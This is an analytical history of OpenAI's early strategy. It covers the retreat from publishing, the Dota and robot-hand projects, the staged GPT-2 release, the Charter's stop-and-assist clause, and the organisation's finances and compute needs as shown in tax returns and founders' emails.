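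This exchange looks bad beside the promise Altman had made to Levy only three weeks before. But the founders soon disclosed that OpenAI might become less open. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a fact-checker at Wired magazine, and Musk approved them. Brockman wrote that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. This was Sutskever's policy, but Brockman did not mention that OpenAI was open partly to help it recruit.

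Sutskever's answer has a more serious weakness than its candour about hiring. His plan works only if the people running it can tell when they are getting close, and in a hard takeoff they would have little warning. By then they could not take back what they had already published.

### Who gains from publishing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Bostrom (2016) agreed that openness would probably do good in the short term by spreading useful software. He also pointed out that talented young researchers want to publish to make their names, which gives any employer a reason to allow it "quite independent of any altruistic concern". Sutskever had given the same reason in private.

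Bostrom worried most about the last stretch before superhuman AI. If everybody has the same algorithms, the leading teams will be close together. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A team with a two-year lead has time to do that, but a team with a one-month lead could not do it without letting a rival that skips the work deploy superhuman AI first. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more teams near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead with an unsafe system.

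He also doubted that many AIs would police one another as Altman hoped. Competition among humans did little to help other hominid species, and AIs built from the same published code might all share the same flaw. But he conceded that openness reduced the risk Musk and Altman said they feared most, that a small group would capture the benefits of AI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, also thought this fear was justified, and asked which parts of AI research should be open and which closed.

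A footnote in Bostrom's paper helps explain why openness might suit a small newcomer. Suppose an AI needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. Someone working alone for y years finds a particular idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all k of them with probability p^k. If n people pool their findings, the probability for each idea is q = 1 − e^(−rny), so the team is (q/p)^k times as likely as one person working alone to find all k ideas. If p is 10%, a team of five has a q of about 41%. It is roughly four times as likely to find one particular idea, and about 69 times as likely to find three.

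Secrecy therefore gives big laboratories an advantage much greater than their difference in size. When everyone publishes, all laboratories start from the same ideas and compete only to find the last one, so their chances are roughly proportional to their numbers of researchers. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. Still, it suggests that a laboratory with a dozen researchers had a selfish interest in Google publishing, and that one way to help preserve the custom was to publish its own work.

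The advantage disappears if computing power matters more than ideas. Bostrom noted that once everyone has the algorithms, whoever has the most compute and data will be ahead. In OpenAI's field, that was Google. Early in 2016, Sutskever thought the field mainly lacked ideas, but by the middle of 2017 he believed that progress depended largely on running very big experiments quickly. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI at Tesla, told Musk that a laboratory that could not seriously compete with Google but kept publishing might be making things worse, because it was helping Google "for free".

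Something like this had already happened by July 2017, when Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump over obstacles. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have minded. Sutskever listed it as progress, next to the robot hand, though people who cared only about beating DeepMind would have been sorry to help it. He may have hoped to impress Musk, a donor who was frightened of DeepMind, but researchers are also proud when other people use their work.

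OpenAI's enthusiasm for papers faded. "We don't encourage paper writing," Brockman told Musk in January 2018, a little over two years after OpenAI had promised to encourage it. He had a motive for putting it that way, because Karpathy had just circulated figures showing Google far ahead in submissions to a leading conference. OpenAI was also still releasing code and blog posts. But its retreat from openness began before it had a for-profit company or a product to protect.

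### Dota 2

OpenAI spent much of its effort in these years on demonstrations. Ordinary research ambition would explain a lot of this, since laboratories without rivals also like to solve hard problems and be admired for it. A laboratory racing a rival should show more specific signs, such as choosing projects because the rival had similar ones, rushing them out, or hiding what might help the rival.

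Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players, each controlling a "hero" with its own powers, try to destroy each other's base. A match lasts around 45 minutes. Players cannot see most of the map, and the benefit of an early choice may only appear half an hour later. In these respects it is harder for a computer than Go, where both players see the whole board. OpenAI began with a much simpler version in which one hero fights another.

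The program learned by self-play. A neural network controls the hero and at first acts almost at random. It plays against a copy of itself, and the training software scores each side on whether it won and on smaller successes along the way. The software then adjusts the network to make moves that led to better results than expected more likely. The next game is against the improved version, so the opponent gets better at the same pace as the learner, and nobody has to supply examples of good play. Sutskever told Musk in June 2017 that self-play was "magical" because it gave an agent exactly the right level of challenge however clever it became. He considered it a key path to AGI.

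A program that has only played against itself may be unable to counter an opponent who does something odd. In mid-July Sutskever reported that the bot had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked among the top 30 in North America, but that people could still beat it by "playing weirdly". Eight days later he wrote that unconventional strategies no longer worked and that the bot was on track to beat all humans within a month. When OpenAI let the public play it in August, some players found new tricks and won.

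OpenAI originally planned to announce in advance that the bot had beaten the best one-on-one player, and then let visitors try it at The International, the game's annual world championship. Brockman told Shivon Zilis on 13 July that Musk had suggested playing someone from the winning team instead. Brockman preferred that idea and asked Musk to make a phone call to arrange it. On 11 August the bot beat Danil Ishutin, a former champion known as Dendi, on stage in Seattle. Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was the first to defeat the world's best players in competitive e-sports, which were "vastly more complex" than chess and Go. The mention of Go was a reference to AlphaGo, although the bot had played only one hero against one hero, not the full game. That evening Musk told his co-founders it was time for OpenAI's next step, which led to the talks about a for-profit company.

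The full game took much more compute. In June 2017 each experiment on the one-hero version used over a thousand processor cores, and Sutskever expected the five-player game to need experiments at least ten times larger. By OpenAI's later account, the bot that beat Dendi trained on 60,000 cores and 256 GPUs. In June 2018 OpenAI presented OpenAI Five, a team of five networks trained on 128,000 cores and 256 newer GPUs, all rented from Google. The team played about 180 years' worth of games against itself every day, a fifth of them against older versions so that it would still be able to beat them.

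OpenAI Five lost two matches at The International that August. Altman told Musk in December that he planned a final tournament early in 2019 against any professional team, on an unrestricted game, for a large cash prize. The match that took place in April 2019 was more limited, because players could choose from only 17 heroes out of more than a hundred. But the opponents were OG, the reigning world champions, and OpenAI Five beat them by two games to none. OpenAI estimated that this version had taken ten months of training and about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. (A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second, kept up for a day.)

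Racing with DeepMind better explains the way OpenAI staged its Dota matches than its choice of game or its heavy use of compute. DeepMind was working on the strategy game StarCraft II over the same period, but this is weak evidence of a race because games had been the field's favourite test since long before OpenAI existed. The compute is weak evidence too, since the bots kept improving as OpenAI added more. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI needed to have "the best AI results each year", and expected its funding needs to grow in step with its results. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that there had been two major demonstrations of working systems in five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot. Brockman was trying to keep an impatient donor and had reason to flatter OpenAI, but he did so by comparing it with DeepMind.

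In April 2018 Zilis passed on Altman's news that OpenAI's five-player Dota bots were doing better than expected. The sharp improvement was "apparently causing people internally to worry" that AGI would come sooner than they had thought. If so, some of OpenAI's urgency came from its own results rather than from Google.

### The robot hand

Competition explains much less of OpenAI's work on robotics. In July 2017 Sutskever announced that a simulated robot hand could solve a Rubik's cube and that the physical one would do so in September. OpenAI did not demonstrate the physical hand solving a cube until October 2019. In the meantime it taught the hand to turn a block to a chosen position, using much the same training software as it used for Dota. The hand learned in a simulation in which friction, weight and lighting kept changing, so that real conditions would be like one more variation.

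The finished system solved the cube about 60% of the time, and only about 20% when it started from the hardest scrambles. In December 2018, Altman was still hoping to show off pen tricks as well. The project had some competitive purpose, since Sutskever listed the cube among the impressive results that OpenAI needed each year. But a laboratory concerned only with DeepMind would hardly have spent two extra years on the cube when it could have moved those people to Dota. The researchers seem to have carried on because the problem was interesting and they thought they could solve it.

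### GPT-2

Language came late in OpenAI's plans. In his December 2018 update to Musk, Altman described Dota and the robot hand first, then mentioned fast progress on language and said he hoped that within a year OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on about 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, the largest version could continue for several paragraphs in a plausible style.

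OpenAI published a paper on the method behind GPT-2 but released only a small version of the model. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, saying people might use it to mass-produce fake news, spam or impersonations. Over the next nine months it released larger versions in stages while it looked for signs of misuse and let a few outside groups study the risks. It released the full model in November 2019, after finding no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller ones.

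Many researchers thought OpenAI had withheld the full model as a publicity stunt. Journalists had seen the model before most scientists could examine it, and their headlines about an AI too dangerous to release were valuable advertising. The method was also public, and that August two recent Brown University graduates replicated the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so withholding it would not have stopped a determined propagandist for long. OpenAI's defenders replied that the field had no custom of considering the risks before publishing, and needed practice because someone would eventually build a model that really was dangerous.

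Altman has since conceded part of the critics' case. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, he wrote in 2026 that the fears about GPT-2 turned out to be overblown, but that they led to OpenAI's strategy of releasing systems step by step. That account is convenient for him, but OpenAI had announced the policy before it had the model. In its Charter of April 2018, it wrote that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing. Sutskever had expected this in 2016, but his concern then was a runaway AI, while OpenAI's concern with GPT-2 was people using the model to deceive others.

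The timing supports the critics more. OpenAI announced GPT-2 less than a month before it unveiled its capped-profit company. By 6 March it had raised a first round and was discussing a multi-billion-dollar investment, so it was a very good time to appear both powerful and responsible. But no published email connects the two announcements, and OpenAI's staff may have sincerely believed in the precaution even though it also brought them publicity.

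Neither explanation has much to do with beating Google. GPT-2 used the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers had introduced in a 2017 paper, and Google had released a strong language model of its own in October 2018. Google had the skill and the computers to reproduce GPT-2 from OpenAI's paper. Withholding the finished model inconvenienced students and small companies, but it would have done very little to hold back DeepMind.

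### The Charter

Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's Charter on 2 April 2018, six weeks after Musk had left the board, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. OpenAI published the Charter a week later as the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The draft had said "creative work", and removing "creative" made the definition harder to meet. A program that surpassed people at writing and design but could not do routine or physical jobs might have met the draft's definition but not the published one.

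Under the heading of technical leadership, OpenAI argued that advice alone would not be enough to deal with the effects of AGI on society, and that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Presumably, the reasoning was that governments and other laboratories listen to those who build the best systems, and that only people who work on such systems understand their dangers. If so, a laboratory that cares about safety has to keep up with laboratories that don't.

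Under "Long-term safety", OpenAI wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

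OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful laboratory that is ahead of it, and to help that laboratory instead, is unusual and addresses the right problem. A careful leader hurries because it fears that whoever is in second place will overtake it. If the runner-up will stop and help, the leader can take its time. The promise matters more coming from a strong laboratory, because a leader has little reason to fear a competitor who is five years behind. To that extent, staying at the cutting edge is compatible with being ready to stop.

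In practice, the promise conflicts with the goal of technical leadership. OpenAI has to compete hard for years to stay at the cutting edge, which gives everyone else a reason to hurry. The better it does, the less likely another project is to get close to AGI first, so the promise would apply mainly if OpenAI fell behind. People who had spent years trying to win would then have to agree that somebody else was about to, based on whatever they could learn about a rival's secret work. They would be strongly tempted to decide that the odds were still below even, or that three years was a better estimate than two.

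OpenAI's leaders would also have to judge whether the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. In 2018 DeepMind was the rival most likely to build AGI first, but in September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had written to Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". Unless they had changed their minds, they would not have considered DeepMind eligible. The promise therefore gave DeepMind little reason to relax, since OpenAI could decide that it did not apply.

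An email that Brockman sent Musk ten weeks before the Charter suggests where the promise came from. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote. To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". It also needed to communicate that it was not willing to destroy the world "in a down-to-the-wire race". Brockman appears to have believed this, and he also saw that it would be useful for others to know he did. In the same email, he proposed growing the staff from about 40 at the beginning of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

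OpenAI does not appear to have acted on the promise by late 2026, though it has cited the clause in its own favour. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, gives the clause as an example of how the company had arranged its incentives to avoid late-stage racing. That November, the board dismissed Altman and briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, a laboratory founded by former OpenAI employees. The talks did not lead to a deal, and it is unclear whether any director had the Charter in mind. Outsiders have invoked the clause more directly. A post summarised in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* argues that Anthropic is the kind of project the Charter describes, and that OpenAI should give up the race to it.

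In April 2026 Altman published a new set of five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer competitor and assist it, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with that clause intact. Euronews (2026) went a little too far in reporting that OpenAI would no longer step aside, because leaving a promise out of a new document is not the same as withdrawing it. However, when OpenAI (2026) set out its public policy agenda in June, it named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work. OpenAI promises in *Our principles* to be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change, and it could start by saying whether it still considers itself bound to stop and assist.

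## Money and computing power: what the accounts show

By the time OpenAI committed in its Charter to staying at the cutting edge, doing so had become expensive. American charities must file a public tax return, Form 990, every year. OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2018 cover the years when the charity did nearly all the work itself, so outsiders can compare what it raised and spent with what its founders said it needed.

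### The billion dollars

OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion in December 2015. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which compiles its tax returns, lists contributions of $13.8 million in 2016, $33.2 million in 2017, $49.9 million in 2018 and $33.6 million in 2019. These total $130.5 million, or 13% of the pledge. OpenAI received less than $8 million more between 2020 and 2024.

The donors look more reliable when their gifts are compared with the founders' private budget rather than the public figure of $1 billion. In February 2016 Musk, Altman and others budgeted for about $105 million in gifts over three years. OpenAI received $96.9 million from 2016 to 2018, or 92% of that. Musk's email about not sounding hopeless suggests that the $1 billion figure was mostly for show. So OpenAI's money trouble in 2018 can't have come mainly from donors failing to give what the founders had budgeted for.

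In 2016 OpenAI received exactly $10 million in cash. The other $3.8 million was a non-cash gift that OpenAI valued as a "loan balance", so a lender had presumably forgiven a debt. OpenAI explained in *Schedule O*, an attachment to its 2018 return, that it counted a $20 million gift in 2018, when the donor paid it, although the donor had pledged it in 2017. If gifts are counted in the year they were pledged, OpenAI raised about $53 million in 2017 and only about $30 million in 2018.

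Musk's share is harder to establish. He wrote on Twitter in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million, but two months later he told CNBC it was around $50 million. In his first complaint against OpenAI, in 2024, he claimed more than $44 million. OpenAI replied that it had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI's figures fit the returns, which show about $138 million in contributions by the end of 2023.

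Most reports from the 2026 trial put Musk's contributions at $38 million. The larger figure may include other support, such as the rent he paid on OpenAI's San Francisco office, but the published figures aren't broken down in a way that would confirm this. The tax returns don't help much either, because they list Musk only as an unpaid director and a charity may leave donors' names out of the public copy.

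Musk gave between 29% and 34% of the $130.5 million, depending on which figure for his donations is right. His side told the court in January 2026 that his $38 million was about 60% of OpenAI's early seed funding. Both can be true, because the 60% is a share of only the earliest money. He was an important donor, especially at the start, but others paid for most of the nonprofit's work. He also gave less than the $60 million he had agreed to in February 2016, and far less than he would have needed to give to keep his promise to cover whatever others did not provide.

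### Staff and cloud computing

OpenAI's spending rose from $11.2 million in 2016 to $51.5 million in 2018. The breakdown for those two years comes from Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* and a companion page on the earlier return, which transcribe the forms line by line. The 2017 cloud figure comes from press accounts of that year's return. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and "pay" includes benefits and payroll taxes.

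| Year | Pay | Cloud computing | Everything else | Total spending | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 13.8 |
| 2017 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 5.0 | 28.7 | 33.2 |
| 2018 | 15.4 | 30.6 | 5.6 | 51.5 | 49.9 |
| 2019 | 0.6 | included in the next column, if any | 2.7 | 3.3 | 33.6 |

Staff cost three times as much as cloud computing in 2016 and twice as much in 2017. In 2018, cloud computing cost twice as much as staff. Total spending grew by $22.9 million that year, and cloud computing accounted for about $22.7 million of the increase. Total pay fell slightly, although the number of people OpenAI employed at some point in the year rose from 99 to 113.

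OpenAI paid Sutskever $1.9 million in 2016, more than a quarter of its spending on staff, after Google had tried hard to keep him. Ian Goodfellow, hired from Google Brain, received $808,000, and Brockman received $175,000. By 2018 Sutskever's pay had fallen to $175,000, and the best-paid employee, John Schulman, earned $542,000. Competition for researchers therefore explains much of what OpenAI spent in its first year, but very little of the increase two years later.

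The row for 2019, which shows total spending down 94%, is nearly useless as a measure of what OpenAI's research cost. OpenAI LP took on most of the staff that year, and its spending does not appear in the charity's accounts. According to the 2020 edition of OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the partnership also had to reimburse the charity for certain research expenses. The charity reported a negative amount for ordinary salaries in 2019, presumably because of these repayments.

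OpenAI also had little money in reserve. At the end of 2017 it owed $3.0 million to its own officers or directors. It had repaid or otherwise cleared that debt by the end of 2018, when it held $18.9 million in cash and had $23.8 million of liabilities, including $15.3 million received in advance and not yet counted as revenue. Its net assets were $2.2 million, enough for about fifteen days at that year's rate of spending. A charity can operate this way for a long time if its donors keep giving, but it can't easily triple its computing budget again.

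### Microsoft's offer

Even $30.6 million may understate how much compute OpenAI used, since cloud companies were willing to sell to it at a steep discount. On 16 September 2016 Altman sent Musk the draft terms of a three-year deal with Microsoft. OpenAI would pay $10 million for computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that would have cost $60 million at list price. If it used less than $10 million worth, it would pay Microsoft the difference. At list price, the computing would have cost $20 million a year, while OpenAI's entire spending for 2016 was $11.2 million.

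In return, Microsoft wanted publicity. OpenAI would try out and give feedback on Microsoft's software for training neural networks, and "evangelize" Azure to other developers as its preferred cloud. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, would announce the partnership together at a company event.

Musk replied that the terms "made me feel nauseous". He suggested that OpenAI let Microsoft donate spare computing time and allow people to know about it, but sign no contract and do no promotion. Either side could then end the arrangement at any time. Altman said that he'd had the same reaction to the marketing section and that Microsoft had already agreed to drop it. He explained that the founders had originally wanted only spare capacity, but the team wanted more certainty that the machines would be available. Musk still wanted "No certainty either way. No contract."

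Four days later his aide Sam Teller reported that Microsoft would do the deal "for a full $50m", with no marketing duties and either side free to end it. OpenAI would make only a good-faith effort to help, at its sole discretion. Teller did not say whether the $50 million was the list price of the computing or Microsoft's subsidy. The subsidy seems more likely to me, because the original discount was also $50 million. Musk agreed on the condition that Microsoft not use the arrangement in its active messaging, and added that not looking like a marketing tool would be worth far more than $50 million.

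Musk was treating compute as something OpenAI could do without. That was reasonable if Sutskever had been right in February that computer clusters mattered less than ideas. But the researchers running the experiments already wanted a guarantee of compute. Within a year Musk had come to agree with them, and in June 2017 he asked his colleagues to find the least expensive way to ensure compute was not a constraint.

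The discount makes it hard to tell from OpenAI's bills how much computing it used. In 2016 it paid $2.3 million for cloud computing that may have been worth several times as much at list price. OpenAI also rented the machines for OpenAI Five from Google, paying with some of the money that donors had given for an alternative to Google.

### Sutskever's memo of July 2017

On 12 July 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman an email with the subject "The business of building AGI". It is the clearest early argument that OpenAI needed much more hardware, and it runs roughly as follows:

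1. People think AI is hard because clever researchers failed at it for decades. But neural networks, one of the oldest and simplest ideas in the field, turned out to work once computers were fast enough.
2. Breakthroughs have consistently come from models that take between seven and ten days to train. If an experiment takes longer, a researcher can't keep it all in mind and improve it. If it takes less time, the researcher will just use a bigger model.
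3. The speed of the available hardware therefore determines how large a model can fit into those seven to ten days, and so what anyone is able to discover.
4. Until recently, nobody could make many GPUs work together on one experiment. A rich company could run more experiments than a university, but it couldn't run a single large one any faster.
5. That had just changed, so a laboratory with many more GPUs could now make discoveries that others couldn't.

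Sutskever had two recent examples for the last step. Google had used about a hundred times the usual compute to search automatically for a better image-classifier design. Facebook had trained a large image model on 256 GPUs nearly 256 times as fast as on a single GPU. A month earlier, Sutskever had told Musk that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly.

Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI laboratory between 15,000 and 20,000. He wrote that DeepMind gave each researcher 50 for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. Google Brain's large jobs apparently used up DeepMind's quotas. OpenAI had 600 GPUs. Sutskever was guessing about competitors' secret facilities while asking a donor for money, so the exact ratios deserve little trust. But even if he overstated the gap between Google Brain and OpenAI by a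 factor of five, Google Brain would still have had about 30 times as many GPUs.

The memo also recommended that OpenAI grow from 55 people to 120 by January 2019 and expand its cluster to 5,000 GPUs as soon as possible, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. OpenAI should also "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to the chips of Cerebras, a start-up designing a very large processor for AI. Hardware spending would have to rise exponentially each year, but Sutskever had reason to believe that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build AGI. The next day Musk told Brockman to do what was needed about the GPUs.

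Sutskever's rule about seven to ten days is the weak point in his argument. He called it a fact about human psychology more than about AI, and he listed no results to support it. It soon failed for the most famous systems. DeepMind trained the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, announced that October, for about 40 days, and OpenAI trained the Dota team that beat the world champions for ten months. Researchers coped with long runs by testing ideas on small models first, or by changing a system while it trained. His broader claim, that more compute would allow discoveries that cleverness alone would not, held up much better than the argument he gave for it.

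His forecasts were mixed too. He expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, and it wasn't. He thought deep learning hardware would speed up tenfold each year for four or five years, so that by about 2021 a single overnight experiment might use enough compute for an "actual chance of waking up to AGI". That also required the right algorithm, which he thought would take another two to four years to find. Someone who believed this in 2017 would have felt great urgency whether or not DeepMind existed. But the memo's measure of OpenAI's position was the number of GPUs its competitors had.

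### DeepMind's accounts

As a British company, DeepMind had to file accounts at Companies House, the public register. It reported staff costs of about £105 million ($140 million) for 2016, £200 million ($260 million) for 2017 and £398 million ($530 million) for 2018, converted at each year's average exchange rate. That was roughly twenty times what OpenAI spent on staff in 2016, sixteen times in 2017 and thirty-four times in 2018.

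DeepMind employed several hundred people by then, compared with about a hundred at OpenAI, so headcount explains only part of the difference in staff costs. DeepMind's staff costs also included the value of shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI's returns leave out the Y Combinator stock it used to pay staff, so the real gap in pay per person was smaller than it appears in the accounts.

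DeepMind's total spending in 2017 was around £350 million (about $450 million), close to sixteen times OpenAI's $28.7 million. This comparison is a limited guide to computing power, because DeepMind used Google's machines, and what one part of Alphabet charges another may differ from what OpenAI would have paid for the same computing. Google Brain, which by Sutskever's estimate had most of the GPUs, published no separate accounts.

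The accounts also show how heavily DeepMind, the profit-seeking rival, depended on Alphabet. Its revenue came from other Alphabet companies, and it lost £470 million in 2018. Alphabet later wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Day to day, DeepMind was much more like a research institute with one very rich patron than a business that had to satisfy customers. Alphabet presumably expected to profit eventually. But unlike OpenAI in 2017, DeepMind had a patron that could lose half a billion pounds in a year without much difficulty.

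### *AI and Compute*

In May 2018 OpenAI made a version of Sutskever's argument in public. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That rate amounts to about an 11.5-fold increase each year. Over the whole period, compute had grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip traditionally did, would have produced a sevenfold increase.

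Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and had been published in enough detail to allow an estimate. Where they could, they counted the multiplications and additions the network needed to process one example, tripled that number to allow for the learning step, and multiplied by the number of examples processed in training. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run, and one-third, assuming that about two-thirds of the chips' capacity went unused.

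AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, illustrates the second method. Its creators trained it for five to six days on two gaming GPUs, each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. Two chips × 1.58 trillion × 5.5 days × one-third comes to about 0.006 petaflop/s-days, the unit OpenAI also used for Dota. AlphaGo Zero, at the other end of the graph, took about 1,900 petaflop/s-days.

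The slope of that graph depends on its endpoints. AlexNet was a student project that ran on two chips anyone could buy in a shop, while AlphaGo Zero was the flagship project of one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. Much of the growth between them came from researchers learning to use thousands of chips at once and companies becoming willing to pay for them. Another increase of that size would cost far more. Ryan Carey made this point within two months, in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018). He calculated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, and concluded that even a very rich country could sustain the trend for only another three and a half to ten years.

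Critics also objected that the graph tracked record-setting runs. Most AI research used far less compute, so the graph didn't show how much an ordinary good laboratory needed. This is a fair criticism of anyone who used the trend as a budget, but it matters less for OpenAI, which meant to set records. Google and DeepMind had set most of the recent records on the graph, so a laboratory that wanted to keep up with the trend was in practice proposing to match Google.

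Growth fell below this trend almost at once. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had taken 31 months earlier. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would by then have used about 550 times as much computing as AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, covered many more systems and found a doubling time of about six months since 2010. Epoch AI, a research institute that Sevilla directs, has since estimated that the computing used to train the largest models grows four to five times a year, and that the figure for leading language models has been about fivefold a year since 2020.

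Epoch estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. If the trend in *AI and Compute* had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run by then would have used about fifty thousand times as many. Training compute also no longer rises with every release. Epoch judged that OpenAI used less to train GPT-5 in 2025 than it had used for GPT-4.5. Estimates for the newest models are rougher than those for 2018, because the leading laboratories now rarely publish the details that Amodei and Hernandez relied on.

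OpenAI was right that compute would grow enormously, but it overstated the speed. I see no reason to think Amodei and Hernandez exaggerated on purpose, since AlphaGo Zero did use as much compute as they said. But the post came from a laboratory that was running short of money for compute, and its staff had to decide in 2018 what to ask for, before anyone could know that growth would slow.

### Projecting the cloud bill

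OpenAI's cloud bill was $7.9 million in 2017. If OpenAI had kept to its own trend of 11.5-fold annual growth in compute, and the bill had grown in proportion with prices unchanged, it would have been about $91 million in 2018 and about $1.05 billion in 2019. The 2019 figure is close to the amount Microsoft committed that July.

This is too high, because hardware gets cheaper. The 2019 figure falls to half if the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, and to a quarter if it halves every year. The table also includes two other projections. One continues OpenAI's actual growth from 2017 to 2018. The other uses the growth rate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Ben Cottier and colleagues, 2024), which found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

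| Assumption | Growth in the bill per year | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, constant prices | 11.5-fold | $91 million | $1,050 million |
| OpenAI's trend, prices halving every two years | 8.2-fold | $64 million | $525 million |
| OpenAI's trend, prices halving every year | 5.8-fold | $46 million | $260 million |
| OpenAI's own growth from 2017 to 2018 | 3.9-fold | $30.6 million (actual) | $118 million |
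| Cost growth found by Cottier and colleagues | 2.4-fold | $19 million | $46 million |

The projections for 2019 differ by a factor of more than twenty. In his memo to Musk, Sutskever wrote that he expected hardware to become ten times faster every year, but also that hardware spending would have to rise exponentially, so he doesn't seem to have expected each dollar to buy ten times as much computing every year. If it had, OpenAI could have kept to its trend for about $10.5 million in 2019, and the range of projections would be even wider.

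The arithmetic is also weak because a cloud bill covers all of a laboratory's experiments, while *AI and Compute* measured only the largest single runs in the world, and the two need not grow together. Epoch estimated that even in 2024, when OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than the final training of the models it released. In 2018, OpenAI's bill was a third of what the trend in *AI and Compute* implied at constant prices, yet it covered enough compute for OpenAI Five, the robot hand and the early language models.

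### What donations could have paid for

OpenAI raised $49.9 million in its best year for contributions and needed about $21 million a year for staff and other non-computing expenses, which left a little under $30 million for compute. Every projection for 2019 in the table exceeds that amount, the lowest by only about $17 million. One generous donor might have covered that gap, but the highest projection was larger than any gift an AI laboratory had ever received.

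The founders disagreed about how much they could raise. On 22 September 2017, two days after the talks about a company broke down, Shivon Zilis reported to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions and was unsure about more. He said the plan for a for-profit company had "irked" Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board and ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. According to Altman, Karnofsky had potentially offered more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman "threw out a $100M figure" as a possible amount.

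What the charity later received fits Altman's estimate. Excluding a $20 million pledge from 2017, it received about $30 million in 2018 and $34 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy never made the larger grant. This doesn't prove Brockman and Sutskever wrong, because they had said it would take a determined effort. Within months, OpenAI was looking for other ways to raise money, and few donors will give $100 million to a charity that may be about to find investors.

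Their needs had also grown quickly. In July, Sutskever had asked for 5,000 GPUs, costing up to $18 million over a year, which donors could have covered. By late August, he and Brockman thought the data centre they needed would cost $100 million on its own, and Zilis suggested that a first investment of between $200 million and $1 billion would satisfy them. These larger figures were consistent with the July memo, which included a forecast that spending would climb. But by then they were planning a company that could sell shares, and people tend to budget more when they expect more money.

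If Brockman and Sutskever were right that they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars from donors, OpenAI could have paid its 2019 cloud bill as a charity, provided the bill kept growing at the same rate. Another year of that growth would have taken the bill to about $460 million in 2020, and they would have had to raise hundreds of millions again.

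## The failed for-profit talks of 2017 and Musk's departure

### The Cerebras merger

Brockman met Musk on 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever sent his memo on hardware. They discussed a "reverse merger" with Cerebras, the chip start-up that Sutskever hoped would put OpenAI far ahead of its rivals. Brockman then texted Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, that the conversation had "turned into talking about structure". Musk had told him that a nonprofit was definitely right early on but might not be right any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed "for a number of reasons", which Brockman did not list.

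Musk had wondered in December 2016 whether the nonprofit was a mistake, but his complaint then was about urgency. Now the question came up because of hardware. Cerebras's shareholders would presumably want cash or shares in return for their own, but OpenAI had little cash and, as a charity, no shares to offer. Musk had not given up on donations, though. Brockman reported in the same message that Musk was on his way to ask for one in Sun Valley, where media and technology executives gather each July.

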